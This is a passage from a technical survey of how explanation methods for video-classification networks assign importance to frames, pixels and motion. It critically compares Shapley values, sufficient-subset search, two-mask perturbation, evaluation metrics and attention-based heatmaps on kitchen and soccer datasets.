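The methods agree well on TSN, probably because it processes frames separately and averages the results, which leaves few interactions between frames. TRN depends on combinations of frames, and the methods divide the credit for a combination differently. In one clip of somebody closing a cupboard, Shapley values highlighted both the open cupboard at the start and the frame in which the door had just closed. The other two methods highlighted only the start, and Grad-CAM gave the closed door a slightly negative value. Anyone who knows the label would find the Shapley explanation more plausible, but that doesn't make it more faithful to the model.

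A majority vote among methods wouldn't show which one is right. Integrated gradients and Grad-CAM both depend on gradients, so their agreement is weak evidence that they are right. The axioms don't identify the right method either. Integrated gradients comes from an extension of Shapley's theory to infinitely many players, yet its correlation with the Shapley values on TRN was only 0.60.

This kind of conflict is common and is known as the disagreement problem. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), data scientists reported that they usually look at the top five to ten features of an explanation, and 18 of the 25 participants also paid close attention to the order of those features. Differences in the top features or their order therefore affect how people use explanations. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) repeats the 2022 paper's warning that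 practitioners have little concrete evidence about which explanation, if any, to trust.

### Frames that are enough on their own

Wijayasingha gives up on dividing the credit. A set of frames S is sufficient if the model's confidence in its original label falls by no more than a chosen fraction τ when only those frames remain:

(Φ(V) − Φ(V_S)) / Φ(V) ≤ τ

Φ(V) is the confidence for the full video and Φ(V_S) the confidence for the reduced one. Most experiments use τ = 0.1, so if the original confidence is 0.9, a sufficient subset must reach at least 0.81. There is no upper limit, so a subset that makes the model far more confident than the full clip does also counts as sufficient.

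The search procedure comes from Carter, Mueller and colleagues (2018), in *What made you do this?*, who used it for text, DNA and images. Adapted to video, it has five steps:

1. Try removing each frame in turn, and run the model each time.
2. Remove for good the frame whose absence leaves the highest confidence.
3. Repeat until no frames remain. The frames that lasted longest rank highest.
4. Put frames back, starting with the highest-ranked, until the set is sufficient.
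5. Set this subset aside and search the remaining frames for another, until they no longer support the decision.

Steps 1 to 3 are called backward selection. According to the preprint, sixteen frames require 135 runs of the model. The number of runs grows with the square of the number of frames, so the method can't be used on hour-long recordings. It can also miss a smaller subset because it never tries most combinations of frames.

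In the earlier example, the two duplicate frames tie for first removal. Whichever is removed, the other still gives 0.8, so each frame is a sufficient subset by itself. With sixteen duplicates, there are sixteen sufficient subsets of one frame each.

Now suppose one frame shows an intact match and the other a broken one, and the model needs both to recognise "bending something until it breaks". Either frame alone gives 0, and both together give 0.8. The Shapley values are the same as before, because each frame contributes 0.8 if it is added second and nothing if it is added first.

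| | Either frame is enough | Both frames are needed |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley value of each frame | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Loss from removing one frame | 0 | 0.8 |
| Sufficient subsets | {1} and {2} | {1, 2} |

Shapley values can't distinguish these two cases, even though a frame missed by the camera would change the decision in one and not in the other. Carter and colleagues describe general versions of both. If any one of several pieces of evidence is enough for the model's decision, their search returns each piece as a separate subset. If the decision requires all the pieces, the search returns one subset that combines them.

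A person can check that a subset of frames is sufficient by running the model on it, but can't confirm a Shapley value of 0.4 with any single run. MC3-18, a convolutional network that Wijayasingha tested on UCF101, needed an average of 1.1 frames per subset, and replacing the full clips with these subsets lowered its accuracy only from 85% to 84%. So it can recognise most of these actions from a still picture. It may still use movement in the full clip, because evidence that is enough on its own didn't necessarily determine the model's decision on the full clip.

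Subsets are also specific to a model. Accuracy fell when Wijayasingha gave MC3-18's subsets to R3D-18, a similar network, and fell considerably more when MC3-18 was given R3D-18's subsets. Carter and colleagues had already found that, for two handwritten-digit networks that were about equally accurate, the subsets from one were typically insufficient for the other.

### Treating near-duplicates as one

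Real videos seldom contain exact duplicates, but redundancy can mislead researchers in much the same way. *Ablation-Corrected Evaluation of Attribution Maps in Echocardiographic Ejection-Fraction Models* (Han and Kim, 2026) examines networks that estimate how much blood the heart's left ventricle pumps out with each beat. This quantity is defined by two moments, when the ventricle is fullest and when it is emptiest, and experts had outlined the ventricle in the frames that show them.

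Han and Kim replaced the ventricle with other ultrasound texture in only those two frames out of 32. The estimate of one network, a VideoMAE transformer, moved no more than when they replaced an unrelated region. They note that anyone who stopped there would conclude that the network didn't use the ventricle at all. When they replaced the ventricle in every frame, the estimate moved twice as much as for the unrelated region. An attribution map gave the two defining frames 0.985 times the share they would receive if every frame counted equally. This is the same problem as with the sixteen duplicates, although this experiment changed regions of frames and the output was a number instead of a label.

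One remedy is to group similar frames before dividing the credit. *MoCKEFA* (Wijayasingha, 2026), a companion preprint, extends a group frame by frame as long as replacing the whole group with a single "keyframe" has little effect on the model's output. Each group then receives one Shapley value. Sixteen duplicates would form one group with a value of 0.8, which describes the clip much better than sixteen values of 0.05.

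The grouped video only approximates the original. At the loosest setting, UCF101 clips shrank to 3.7 groups on average, and 98% kept their label. Something-Something V2 clips shrank to 5.9 groups, and 89% kept theirs. For the other 11%, the values would explain a decision that the model didn't make about the original video. Stricter settings reduce this problem but leave more groups.

### How to remove a frame

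The results of all these experiments depend on what the model receives in place of a missing frame. *What Makes a Video a Video* (Huang, Ramanathan and colleagues, 2018) showed how much this can matter. C3D labelled 79% of UCF101 clips correctly from all sixteen frames, but only 54% when it received one frame repeated sixteen times. The 25-point drop may reflect the model's response to repeated frames as well as the loss of motion.

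To test this, Huang and colleagues trained a generator to turn one frame into a full clip with invented movement, so that the features inside C3D would resemble those of a real clip. They also used C3D's confidence to choose the frame. The gap shrank to 6 points, although the model still received none of the video's real motion. They concluded that most of the original drop came from the unfamiliarity of a frozen clip, but some of the 19 recovered points came from the better choice of frame.

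Price and Damen avoid artificial clips because their multi-scale model accepts shorter sequences. In *MoCKEFA*, Wijayasingha objects that the resulting values explain the new model instead of the original one. The objection is fair for TRN, because Price and Damen replaced its final classifiers, so anyone who uses the original TRN has an explanation of a closely related model. It doesn't apply to TSN, which already accepts any number of frames.

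Wijayasingha does not change the model and uses forward-fill, which replaces each missing frame with the nearest remaining frame before it, or after it if there is none before. The filled clip looks like a slideshow but contains only real frames. If only frames 3 and 6 of an eight-frame clip remain, the model receives frames 3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 6, 6, 6.

Wijayasingha compared ways of filling the gaps by measuring how far each one shifted the model's confidences from those for the original video, using Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when nothing changes. For MC3-18 on UCF101, the divergence was 0.0004 with forward-fill and about 0.001 with all-zero frames or an average frame. For V-JEPA 2 on Something-Something V2, it was 0.011 with forward-fill and 0.019 with the other two. Forward-fill shifted the confidences least on both datasets, but its effect on V-JEPA 2 was about thirty times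 its effect on MC3-18. This would make sense if V-JEPA 2 relies more on change between frames, because freezing a frame removes that change.

A small shift could mean that the replacement is neutral, but it could also mean that the replacement still contains the information it was meant to remove. Wijayasingha rejects generated frames for this reason. A good generator could reconstruct a ball's position in a missing frame from its positions before and after. Copying a neighbouring frame has the same weakness when that frame is nearly identical to the missing one.

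### A test that favours the search

Wijayasingha judged the frame rankings by insertion AUC, where higher is better. The tests used MC3-18 and R3D-18 on UCF101, and V-JEPA 2 and TimeSformer on six videos per class from Something-Something V2.

| Ranking method | MC3-18 | R3D-18 | V-JEPA 2 | TimeSformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backward selection | 0.764 | 0.699 | 0.783 | 0.657 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.709 | 0.597 | 0.591 | 0.477 |
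| Grad-CAM | 0.737 | 0.543 | 0.511 | 0.410 |
| Sampled Shapley values | 0.657 | 0.555 | 0.573 | 0.463 |
| Random order | 0.657 | 0.556 | 0.572 | 0.460 |

Backward selection has the highest insertion AUC by a wide margin, but this metric measures almost the same thing that the search maximises. At each step, the search removes frames and keeps the set that gives the highest confidence. Insertion AUC then adds the frames back in reverse order and measures the model's confidence on those same sets. The other methods weren't designed to maximise this quantity, so we can't conclude from their lower scores that they misdescribe the model.

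In *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics*, Zhou and Shah (2022) studied this situation with a classifier of film reviews. They searched directly for the explanation with the best score on a measure that combines insertion and deletion. The search reached 0.720, compared with 0.649 for LIME, the best established method. They argue that if a metric really represents the quality of an explanation, researchers may as well optimise it, and their searched explanations also did well on several other measures. The frame rankings still need a comparable check on a measure that the search didn't optimise. A deletion test is one candidate, but it would penalise a correct subset whenever a duplicate of its evidence remained in the clip.

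The rival methods also scored puzzlingly low. Sampled Shapley values scored within 0.003 of random order on all four models, which suggests a poor approximation more than a flaw in Shapley's idea. In Wijayasingha's *MoCKEFA*, frame-by-frame Shapley values computed with a different approximation clearly beat random order on Something-Something V2 (0.380 against 0.462 on a deletion test, where lower is better). Grad-CAM fell below random order on three of the four models. On both Something-Something V2 models, even a method that picks representative frames without using the classifier beat integrated gradients, Grad-CAM and the sampled Shapley values.

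The preprint's second measure is the relative loss of confidence when only the chosen frames remain. Its results for V-JEPA 2 and TimeSformer are identical to four decimal places for all eight methods. Two different networks are unlikely to produce this by chance, so at least one row is probably a copying error. The average subset sizes for R3D-18 and V-JEPA 2 also match at all six thresholds. These figures are best set aside until there is a corrected version.

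Wijayasingha also suggests that models with a larger number of sufficient subsets tend to be more accurate. V-JEPA 2 had 3.6 subsets per video and 67% accuracy, while TimeSformer had 1.9 subsets and 48% accuracy. But V-JEPA 2 received sixteen frames and TimeSformer eight, and a longer clip has room for more subsets that don't overlap.

### Tracing mistakes to frames

The subsets are most useful when a model gets a video wrong, because the search can run once for the predicted label and once for the correct one. MC3-18 recognised only 20% of the UCF101 videos of handstand walking and labelled nearly 30% of the rest as handstand push-ups. Most subsets for UCF101 contained a single frame. Wijayasingha sorted several subsets for handstand push-ups by hand into three groups, according to how far the arms were extended, and frames of handstand walking could easily fit these groups. A single frame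 of someone upside down doesn't show whether they are about to step or bend their arms. The likely remedy is a model or training set that makes better use of movement, which would have been hard to infer from the accuracy figure alone.

V-JEPA 2 made a subtler mistake on a video of a coin. The correct label was "moving something across a surface without it falling down", but the model predicted "pushing something so that it almost falls off but doesn't". The subsets for the wrong label came mainly from the end of the video, where the coin reaches the edge of the table. The subset for the correct label came from earlier frames, and keeping only that subset raised the confidence in the correct label only from 0.22 to 0.27. A person who watches the clip may well decide that both labels fit, in which case the explanation reveals a problem with the dataset's labels more than with the model.

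In another video, a person puts an object into a backpack and takes it out again. The correct label was "pretending to put something into something", but V-JEPA 2 predicted "stuffing something into something". The subsets for its prediction came mostly from the early part of the clip. The subset for the correct label included frame 11, in which the object comes back out, and keeping only this subset raised the model's confidence in the correct label from 0.09 to 0.91. The model could therefore classify the clip correctly from these frames, but the other frames outweighed them in the full clip.

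Wijayasingha goes further and argues that the model has learned to associate "stuffing" with patterns that leave out the later frames. The subsets are weaker evidence for this. When the later frames are missing, forward-fill gives the model a clip in which the object goes into the backpack and stays there, and a perfect classifier would also call that stuffing.

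## Separating appearance from motion in kitchen videos

A classifier that labels a clip "put-down plate" may be relying on the plate's appearance or the hand's downward movement. Vasu and colleagues imagine this classifier in a kitchen robot with a camera on its hand. Engineers who know that the model relies on appearance can prepare for blocked views and lookalikes such as a flat lid, while those who know that it relies on movement can prepare for a new camera angle or frame rate.

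Ranking frames can't separate the influence of appearance from that of motion, because a frame shows both the plate and the position of the hand. Vasu and colleagues therefore compute two masks for each clip, one over pixels and one over frames. Earlier researchers had tried to separate the two influences with a single map.

### Filtering a heatmap for change

*Explaining Motion Relevance for Activity Recognition in Video Deep Learning Models* introduced selective relevance, a filter that looks for motion in a heatmap by removing the parts that stay constant over time. It measures how much the relevance of each point changes between neighbouring frames, and keeps the point only if the change exceeds a threshold. A tree with a relevance of 0.4 in every frame is removed, while a runner's leg whose relevance jumps from 0.1 to 0.6 can stay. The filter uses changes in relevance rather than in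 pixels because a tree swaying in the wind changes the pixels without necessarily affecting the label.

In a test on C3D with 1,010 videos from UCF101, the filter increased the share of highlighted pixels that were in places where optical flow detected movement. This share rose from 27.8% to 41.1% for deep Taylor maps and from 28.2% to 36.1% for Grad-CAM. The filter adds a millisecond at most, so it could also run on live webcam video.

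A higher overlap shows that a map marks moving things, but not that the classifier used their movement. Guided backpropagation reached 47.5% overlap without any filter, although it failed Adebayo and colleagues' randomisation checks. The areas it highlighted overlapped by only 2.8% with those in the deep Taylor maps.

The filter removed about 90% of the relevance from the deep Taylor maps and 97% from the Grad-CAM maps. The researchers took this as evidence that C3D relies mostly on static context. But these figures depend heavily on the filter's threshold of four standard deviations. At most one in sixteen values in any set can be that far from the average, so the filter would discard most of a dense map whatever the network had learned. A wheel spinning in one place could also keep the same relevance throughout, so steady relevance doesn't prove that the evidence is static. Because C3D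 gives extra relevance to the first and last frames of a clip, the relevance of a motionless object might also change enough to pass the filter.

### One mask over space and time

Selective relevance never tests the classifier on an altered clip. Li, Wang and colleagues, in *Towards Visually Explaining Video Understanding Networks with Perturbation*, did this with a mask that keeps some pixels sharp and blurs the rest. They adapted extremal perturbation, a method for photographs, which fixes the share v of pixels to keep and looks for the mask that leaves the classifier most confident:

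M_v = argmax Φ(M ⊗ X), over all masks M that keep a share v of the pixels

Here X is the clip, M ⊗ X is the partly blurred clip, and Φ is the confidence in the label. Repeating the search with different values of v gives the smallest mask that keeps the confidence above a chosen level.

When applied to video without changes, the search tended to produce scattered fragments and favour the first and last frames. Li and colleagues checked the timing by joining each kitchen action to neighbouring footage that didn't show it. For R(2+1)D, a 3D convolutional network, the frame with the highest mask value fell within the action in only 34% of clips. Their own method, STEP (spatio-temporal extremal perturbation), raised this to 47% by adding a penalty that gathers the sharp pixels into rounded blobs spanning several frames. This made the masks more plausible, but the scattered ones may have been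 more faithful if R(2+1)D did rely on the end frames, as C3D seems to.

In *Spatio-Temporal Perturbations for Video Attribution*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2021) extended the tests and found that 5% of the pixels could be enough for a confident prediction. For basketball, those pixels could show the backboard instead of the player. A single mask can reveal this dependence on scenery. But if the mask had kept the ball, we couldn't tell from it whether the classifier needed the ball's appearance or its motion.

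Uchiyama, Sogi and colleagues, in *Visually explaining 3D-CNN predictions for video classification*, cover small parts of a clip and measure how the classifier's confidence changes. A fixed square might hide a skateboard in one frame and the road in the next, so they move each square with the optical flow. They also group squares that move alike and hide them together. Their method took 0.7 seconds per clip, compared with 18.7 seconds for STEP. But hiding a skateboard throughout a clip removes both its appearance and its motion, so a drop in confidence doesn't show which one mattered.

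### How the two masks work

The kitchen classifiers that Vasu and colleagues explain have two outputs, one for the noun ("plate") and one for the verb ("put down"). The classifier itself stays unchanged. The appearance mask Mₐ gives every pixel in every frame a value between 0 and 1, and the motion mask Mₘ gives each whole frame such a value. Each round of the search has four steps:

1. Blur the pixels outside the appearance mask.
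2. Discard the frames whose motion value is 0.5 or lower, and replace each with a copy of the nearest kept frame, including its blur.
3. Run the classifier on the edited clip and calculate a loss, a number that is lower for better masks.
4. Adjust both masks slightly to reduce the loss.

The search takes 500 rounds, or about 12 seconds per clip. In one clip that TSM labelled "pour water", the motion mask kept frames 3 and 6 of the eight frames, numbered 0 to 7. Copies of frame 3 replaced frames 0, 1, 2 and 4, and copies of frame 6 replaced frames 5 and 7. Both kept frames show a hand operating the tap above a pot, and the appearance mask covered the tap, the pot and the hand.

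Copying frames removes motion only within each run of identical frames. The edited clip still jumps once, from frame 3 to frame 6, although Vasu and colleagues write that copying reduces the temporal dynamics to exactly zero. Copying also removes anything that only the discarded frames showed, so a frame may stay in the motion mask because it gives the clearest view of an object. It is safer to read this mask as showing when the evidence appears than as showing movement.

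Keeping a frame is an all-or-nothing choice, so a small change to the mask usually leaves the edited clip unchanged and doesn't show which way to adjust the mask. The software therefore uses a straight-through estimator, which makes the all-or-nothing choice when running the classifier but calculates the adjustments as if it had blended the candidate frames.

The loss adds up six terms:

L = −log p(noun) − log p(verb) + λ_A·A_pixels + λ_M·A_frames + λ_S·K + λ_D·S

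The λs are weights that Vasu and colleagues tuned on separate clips. The first two terms are small when the classifier remains confident in its original noun and verb. The two area terms, A, grow when a mask exceeds its budget. STEP also penalizes masks below the budget, so its masks fill the budget even when fewer pixels would be enough. With the one-sided penalty, the appearance mask had an area budget of 20% on EPIC-Kitchens-55 and covered about 10%. K groups the kept pixels into connected regions, as in STEP.

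The separation term S discourages the search from marking pixels in frames that it has discarded:

S = average of Mₐ × (1 − Mₘ) over all pixels

A pixel with an appearance value of 0.8 contributes 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 if its frame has a motion value of 0.1, but only 0.08 if its frame has a motion value of 0.9.

Something-Something V2 gives each clip a single label rather than a separate noun and verb. For this dataset, Vasu and colleagues use one confidence term and add another term that favours motion masks resembling the amount of optical flow in each frame.

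### Results on three datasets

EPIC-Kitchens-55 and EGTEA Gaze+ are collections of kitchen videos filmed from the cook's point of view. The deletion tests treat the two masks separately. One test blurs the highest-valued pixels first and follows the confidence in the noun, and the other freezes the highest-valued frames first and follows the confidence in the verb. On Something-Something V2, both follow the single label. STEP has no frame mask of its own, so Vasu and colleagues added one for the frame test. These are the results for TSM:

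| | EPIC-Kitchens-55 | EGTEA Gaze+ | Something-Something V2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clips | 9,385 | 400 | 200 |
| Pixel deletion AUC, two masks | 0.10 | 0.27 | 0.11 |
| Pixel deletion AUC, STEP | 0.23 | 0.51 | 0.17 |
| Frame deletion AUC, two masks | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.11 |
| Frame deletion AUC, STEP with frame mask | 0.62 | 0.79 | 0.44 |
| Pixels kept, two masks | 10.3% | 12.4% | 22.8% |
| Pixels kept, STEP | 66.1% | 56.4% | 78.9% |
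| Frames kept, two masks | 24.5% | 37.9% | 22.1% |
| Clips with the same prediction from the kept frames | 98% | 99% | 13% |

With only the tenth of the pixels marked by the appearance masks for EPIC-Kitchens-55 kept sharp, TSM made the same prediction in 97% of clips. When the other nine tenths were kept sharp instead, the prediction changed in only 44%. The mask therefore shows one place where TSM could find its evidence, but in most clips the remaining pixels were also enough, much like duplicate frames that are each enough on their own.

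Some of the difference in size from STEP may come from the settings used. Li and colleagues ran STEP with budgets of 5% to 20% of the pixels, but in this comparison it kept 56% to 79%.

The frame deletion test probably favours the two-mask method as well. It starts from a clip that the appearance mask has already blurred, and the separation term makes this mask avoid the discarded frames. Once the test freezes the kept frames, little sharp evidence remains. STEP's larger masks leave evidence in nearly every frame, so the classifier's confidence falls more slowly. In a smaller experiment on EGTEA, adding the separation term cut the frame deletion AUC from 0.48 to 0.08. Running the test on the unblurred clip would be fairer.

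The results are weakest on Something-Something V2, the dataset where motion matters most. The kept frames preserved TSM's prediction in only 13% of clips, and TimeSformer's in 41%. Freezing these frames lowers the confidence, so they contribute to the decision but aren't enough to produce it. Extremal perturbation with an added frame mask also did better than the two masks on pixel deletion, with an AUC of 0.08.

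The optical flow term also makes these results harder to interpret, because when a motion mask follows the movement in a clip, we can't tell how much of this comes from the classifier and how much from the term. In a test on 50 clips, the correlation between the motion values and the amount of flow was 0.37 with the term and −0.21 without it, so the search alone tended to give higher motion values to frames with less movement.

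The results of the same test don't match the main results. With the flow term, the masks kept 67.1% of frames and preserved the prediction in 46.5% of clips, compared with 22.1% and 13% in the main experiment. Without the term, the figures were 37.7% and 17.5%, which are closer to the main results. A different selection of clips might account for some of the discrepancy, but the paper doesn't explain it.

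### The dispute over insertion and deletion

Vasu and colleagues rely on deletion AUC because their method does not have the best insertion AUC. On EPIC-Kitchens-55, its pixel insertion score was 0.44, while a single-mask version scored 0.59. They argue that insertion unfairly favors larger masks.

Their proof compares two masks that rank the pixels in the same order, but the smaller mask stops at a share a₁ of the pixels and the larger one continues to a₂. After a₁, the smaller mask has no ranked pixels left to restore, and the proof assumes that its curve stays flat almost to the end. The curve for the larger mask keeps climbing with a slope of at least σ, which adds a triangle to its area:

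AUC₂ − AUC₁ ≥ ½σ(a₂ − a₁)²

If the masks cover 10% and 60% of the pixels and the slope is 0.4, the larger mask gains at least ½ × 0.4 × 0.5² = 0.05.

The proof's weak point is its assumption that both masks are faithful. If the extra pixels in the larger mask raise the classifier's confidence, they are part of the evidence and the smaller mask omits them, so the larger mask's higher score would be justified. The proof describes how the score behaves more convincingly than it shows that the score is unfair.

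Vasu and colleagues also ran a test that doesn't need the assumption. They built artificial masks with a fixed share of pixels from a gradient ranking and the rest chosen at random, then increased the mask size from 5% to 60% of the clip. With 90% of the pixels from the ranking, the insertion score rose from 0.314 to 0.505, and the deletion score improved from 0.242 to 0.218. Size affects both measures, but it affects insertion much more. The test has a limit similar to the proof's, because a mask twelve times as large also contains many more of the highly ranked pixels.

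Li and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion, finding deletion much less reliable than insertion. In their longer paper, they checked how consistently each measure ranks five attribution methods across videos, giving less weight to videos where random maps beat many of the methods. On average, deleting random pixels even lowered the confidence more than deleting the pixels that Grad-CAM ranked highest. Their explanation is that scattered holes can confuse a network even when a person still recognises the picture. STEP wasn't among the five methods, so the check wasn't built around it. The objection applies less to the two masks, which are smooth and use blur, but it is still a reason to be careful with small differences in deletion AUC.

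The choice of measure can reverse the ranking of methods. When Uchiyama and colleagues compared methods on UCF101, STEP had the best deletion scores and the worst insertion scores. On the R3D network, STEP scored 0.145 on deletion, compared with 0.155 for their own moving squares, and 0.555 on insertion, compared with 0.671.

A failed mask can also get a good deletion score. When Vasu and colleagues made the separation weight very small on Something-Something V2, the motion mask collapsed, and the frames it kept preserved the prediction in about 4% of clips. Yet the frame deletion AUC dropped to 0.026, where lower is better. They conclude that a low deletion score alone isn't evidence of a good explanation. Their main result on this dataset, a deletion score of 0.11 with 13% of predictions preserved, may be a milder case of the same failure.

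### Leaks between the masks

The appearance mask is supposed to show evidence for the noun, and the motion mask evidence for the verb, but the loss doesn't enforce this. The classifier computes both confidences from the same edited clip, so either confidence can affect either mask. If blurring the hand lowers the confidence in "put down", the search will keep the hand sharp. A mask that covers both the hand and the plate therefore doesn't show that the hand was evidence for "plate".

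Vasu and colleagues measured this leak on 200 EGTEA clips. For each mask, they divided the strength of the unintended gradient by that of the intended one, so 0 would mean no leak. The median was 0.85 for the appearance mask and 1.23 for the motion mask, so in the typical clip the noun influenced the motion mask more than the verb did. Vasu and colleagues acknowledge that the separation depends on what the classifier has learned, and propose blocking the unintended gradients in future versions.

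Using separate noun and verb terms still helped somewhat. In a test on 50 clips, replacing them with one blended term worsened the pixel deletion AUC from 0.128 to 0.152 and the frame deletion AUC from 0.234 to 0.285. Neither metric measures how well the masks separate the two kinds of evidence. A more direct test would track the model's confidence in the verb while blurring pixels, and its confidence in the noun while freezing frames. Both should stay fairly steady if the masks separate the evidence well.

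### Auditing the verb "wash"

To look for patterns across videos, Vasu and colleagues grouped 200 EGTEA clips by the verb TSM predicted. They then looked for verbs that normally involve movement but had few kept frames and high confidence.

| Verb predicted by TSM | Average confidence | Average frames kept, out of 8 | Number of clips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wash | 89.5% | 0.8 | 5 |
| Cut | 84.9% | 1.4 | 10 |
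| Move around | 77.6% | 1.5 | 4 |
| Close | 87.5% | 1.67 | 3 |

"Wash" stands out because the motion mask kept less than one frame on average. Vasu and colleagues hypothesise that TSM may recognise washing from a sink or running water instead of hand movements, but there are good reasons not to treat this as established.

Five clips is a small sample, especially since the ranking picks out the most extreme verbs. An average of 0.8 means that the masks kept four frames in total, so in at least one clip they kept none. When a mask keeps no frames, the published formula replaces each frame with another one, chosen for its nearness and motion value. These copies may come from several different frames, so the edited clip may still contain movement. The paper also doesn't make clear whether the confidence of about 90% is for the edited clips or the originals. If it is for the originals, it doesn't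 show that TSM could recognise washing without movement.

Vasu and colleagues propose an intervention that would test the idea, though they report no results from it. The intervention is to repeat the frame with the most appearance evidence for the whole clip and run TSM again. Confidence should stay high for "wash" if it depends on static cues, and fall for a verb that depends on motion. A high score would be informative, but a low one would be ambiguous because Huang and colleagues found that frozen clips can lower a network's accuracy simply by being unfamiliar. The proposed companion test keeps the clip's appearance and changes the path of the movement.

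Even a high score on a frozen clip wouldn't prove that TSM uses a shortcut, because a still of soapy hands scrubbing a plate is good evidence of washing, and a person would accept it too. To find out whether the sink alone is enough for TSM to predict "wash", an engineer would need clips that show a sink but no washing, such as someone filling a pot under a running tap. If TSM labelled those clips "wash" as well, that would show it uses a shortcut.

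## Comparing soccer models with annotated evidence

In *SoccerLens*, Elsharkawi, Sait and colleagues (2026) had professional annotators draw boxes around the evidence a classifier should use in 200 clips of televised soccer matches. They then checked whether the heatmaps of three models fell inside these boxes. The two specialised models named the right event in almost two thirds of the clips, but less than 40% of the total strength of their heatmaps was inside the boxes. Elsharkawi and colleagues conclude that these models often rely on shortcuts. That may be true, but a faulty attribution method could produce the same result.

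### Three kinds of cue

Each clip lasts 30 seconds, and the models receive one frame per second. The clips cover 13 kinds of event, from 24 goals down to 3 red cards. The annotators separated cues that define an event from cues that only accompany it:

| Event | Primary cues | Secondary cues | Common cues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Shot, ball, assist | Goalmouth, goalkeeper, net | Celebration, scoreboard update, cheering fans |
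| Throw-in | Player throwing, player receiving | Both players in one box | Ball going out of play, referee |
| Substitution | Fourth official's board, players entering or leaving | Both players in one box | On-screen TV panel |

They found at least one cue in 2,209 of the 6,000 frames, or about 11 frames per clip.

SigLIP is a general image-and-text model with no attention between frames. It predicts the event whose name best matches the 30 frames. MatchVision, from *Towards Universal Soccer Video Understanding*, was developed for soccer and alternates between attention within frames and attention across them. SoccerMaster has a similar design, but it was also trained to detect players and locate the pitch.

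Four scores compare the heatmaps with the boxes. "Energy" is the share of the heatmap's total strength that lies inside the boxes. "Pointing" is how often the brightest pixel in a frame lies inside a box. The other two are intersection over union (IoU) scores, which divide the overlap between two sets of pixels or frames by the size of their union. Spatial IoU compares the pixels inside the boxes with the pixels at least half as bright as the brightest one. Temporal IoU compares the annotated frames with the frames whose average brightness is more than half that of the frame with the highest average.

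| Score, primary cues only / all cues | SigLIP | MatchVision | SoccerMaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 16.5% / 22.7% | 26.3% / 39.2% | 24.4% / 37.0% |
| Pointing | 24.7% / 28.0% | 30.3% / 44.3% | 35.6% / 49.8% |
| Spatial IoU | 3.4% / 2.9% | 6.8% / 7.4% | 4.0% / 3.5% |
| Temporal IoU | 19.3% / 28.7% | 11.9% / 15.3% | 8.1% / 15.4% |
| Accuracy | 7.5% | 62.5% | 66.0% |

MatchVision's accuracy is well below the figure of up to 84% that The Decoder reported from the developers' own tests on 24 types of event.

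Individual heatmaps suggest where the models go wrong. On a throw-in, MatchVision's heatmap highlighted the TV panel and players who weren't involved. On a penalty, SoccerMaster's heatmap highlighted a running player instead of the one taking the shot. The models did better on yellow and red cards, where the heatmaps marked the card in the referee's hand. These examples come from one randomly chosen clip per event.

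### What the scores can support

The 50% mark has no special meaning here, though Elsharkawi and colleagues emphasise that no model exceeds it on any score. A completely even heatmap would have an energy score equal to the share of the picture that the boxes cover. MatchVision's 39% is therefore about four times what an even map would get if the boxes cover a tenth of the picture, but no better than chance if they cover 40%. The paper doesn't report a chance level.

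Based on the published numbers, a map that marks every frame as important would have a temporal IoU of 2,209 / 6,000, or about 37%, which is higher than any of the three models. A map that marks very few frames can score low even if all of them are correct. In a clip with 11 annotated frames, a map that marks only two, both correctly, scores 2/11, or 18%. The specialised models' scores of about 15% could therefore mean that their maps mark the wrong frames or very few frames.

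This matters for the paper's most striking claim, that training on soccer makes a model worse at finding the right moment. SigLIP has the highest temporal IoU, but its accuracy is only 7.5%, about the same as guessing randomly among 13 events and lower than the 12% it would get by always answering "goal". SigLIP also has no mechanism for weighing one frame against another, so its heatmaps may be spread more evenly over the clip, which raises temporal IoU.

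The evidence that a model can be more accurate without being better grounded is also weaker than it looks. SoccerMaster labelled seven more clips correctly than MatchVision, a small difference in a sample of 200. It had lower energy and spatial IoU but a better pointing score. The averages also combine correctly and incorrectly labelled clips, so they don't directly show how often a model was right for the wrong reason.

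The "all cues" score, which adds the common cues, would also credit a model that recognises substitutions only from the TV panel, because the panel counts as a common cue for a substitution. The primary-cue score is stricter, but some primary evidence may be missing from the input. For example, the ball can cross the goal line between two frames a second apart, and then the celebration may be the best evidence the model has.

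### From attention weights to a heatmap

The heatmaps depend on how the researchers turn a transformer's attention into an attribution. In each attention layer, a token has three lists of numbers, called a query, a key and a value. Matching one token's query with another token's key gives a score, and softmax turns these scores into weights:

A = softmax(QKᵀ / √d)

Q and K contain all the queries and keys, and d is the length of each query. Each row of A belongs to one token, and its weights add up to 1. The layer multiplies every token's value by its weight in the row and adds up the results. If the row for a token on the thrower has weights of 0.7 for the TV panel, 0.2 for the ball and 0.1 for the token itself, most of the sum comes from the panel. A layer does this in several parallel "heads", each with its own queries, keys and values.

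The weight of 0.7 doesn't measure the panel's importance, as Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2020) explain in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization*. The weight doesn't show what the value contains or what later layers do with it, so the panel could count against "throw-in" or have no effect. Tokens in later layers also contain information from other places, so a high weight on one of them may reflect something elsewhere in the picture. An older method called rollout follows attention through all the layers by multiplying their matrices, but it produces the same map whichever label it is supposed to explain. *Attention mechanisms in neural networks* (2026) still calls the difference between attention as a mechanism and attention as an explanation an open research question.

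Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2021), in *Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers*, multiply each attention weight by its gradient, which is how quickly the label's score would change if that weight changed:

Ā = average over heads of (∇A ⊙ A)⁺

The symbol ⊙ means multiplying matching entries, and ⁺ means replacing negative results with zero. The panel, with a weight of 0.7 and a gradient of −1, has a product of −0.7 and so receives zero, while the ball, with a weight of 0.2 and a gradient of 3, receives 0.6. This method leaves out evidence against the label, as does the propagation rule that Anders and colleagues used. It can also miss evidence whose effect has already levelled off, as any single gradient can.

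To combine the layers, the method keeps a table R of how relevant each original token is to each current one. Before the first layer, every token contains only itself, so R has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Each layer then updates it:

R ← R + Ā·R

Suppose the thrower's token attends to the ball's token with a weighted relevance of 0.5 in one layer, and the classification token attends to the thrower's token with a weighted relevance of 0.4 in the next. The classification token's row in R then gives 0.4 to the thrower and 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 to the ball, although the classification token never attended to the ball directly. Arranging that row as a grid of patches produces the heatmap.

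### When space and time are separate

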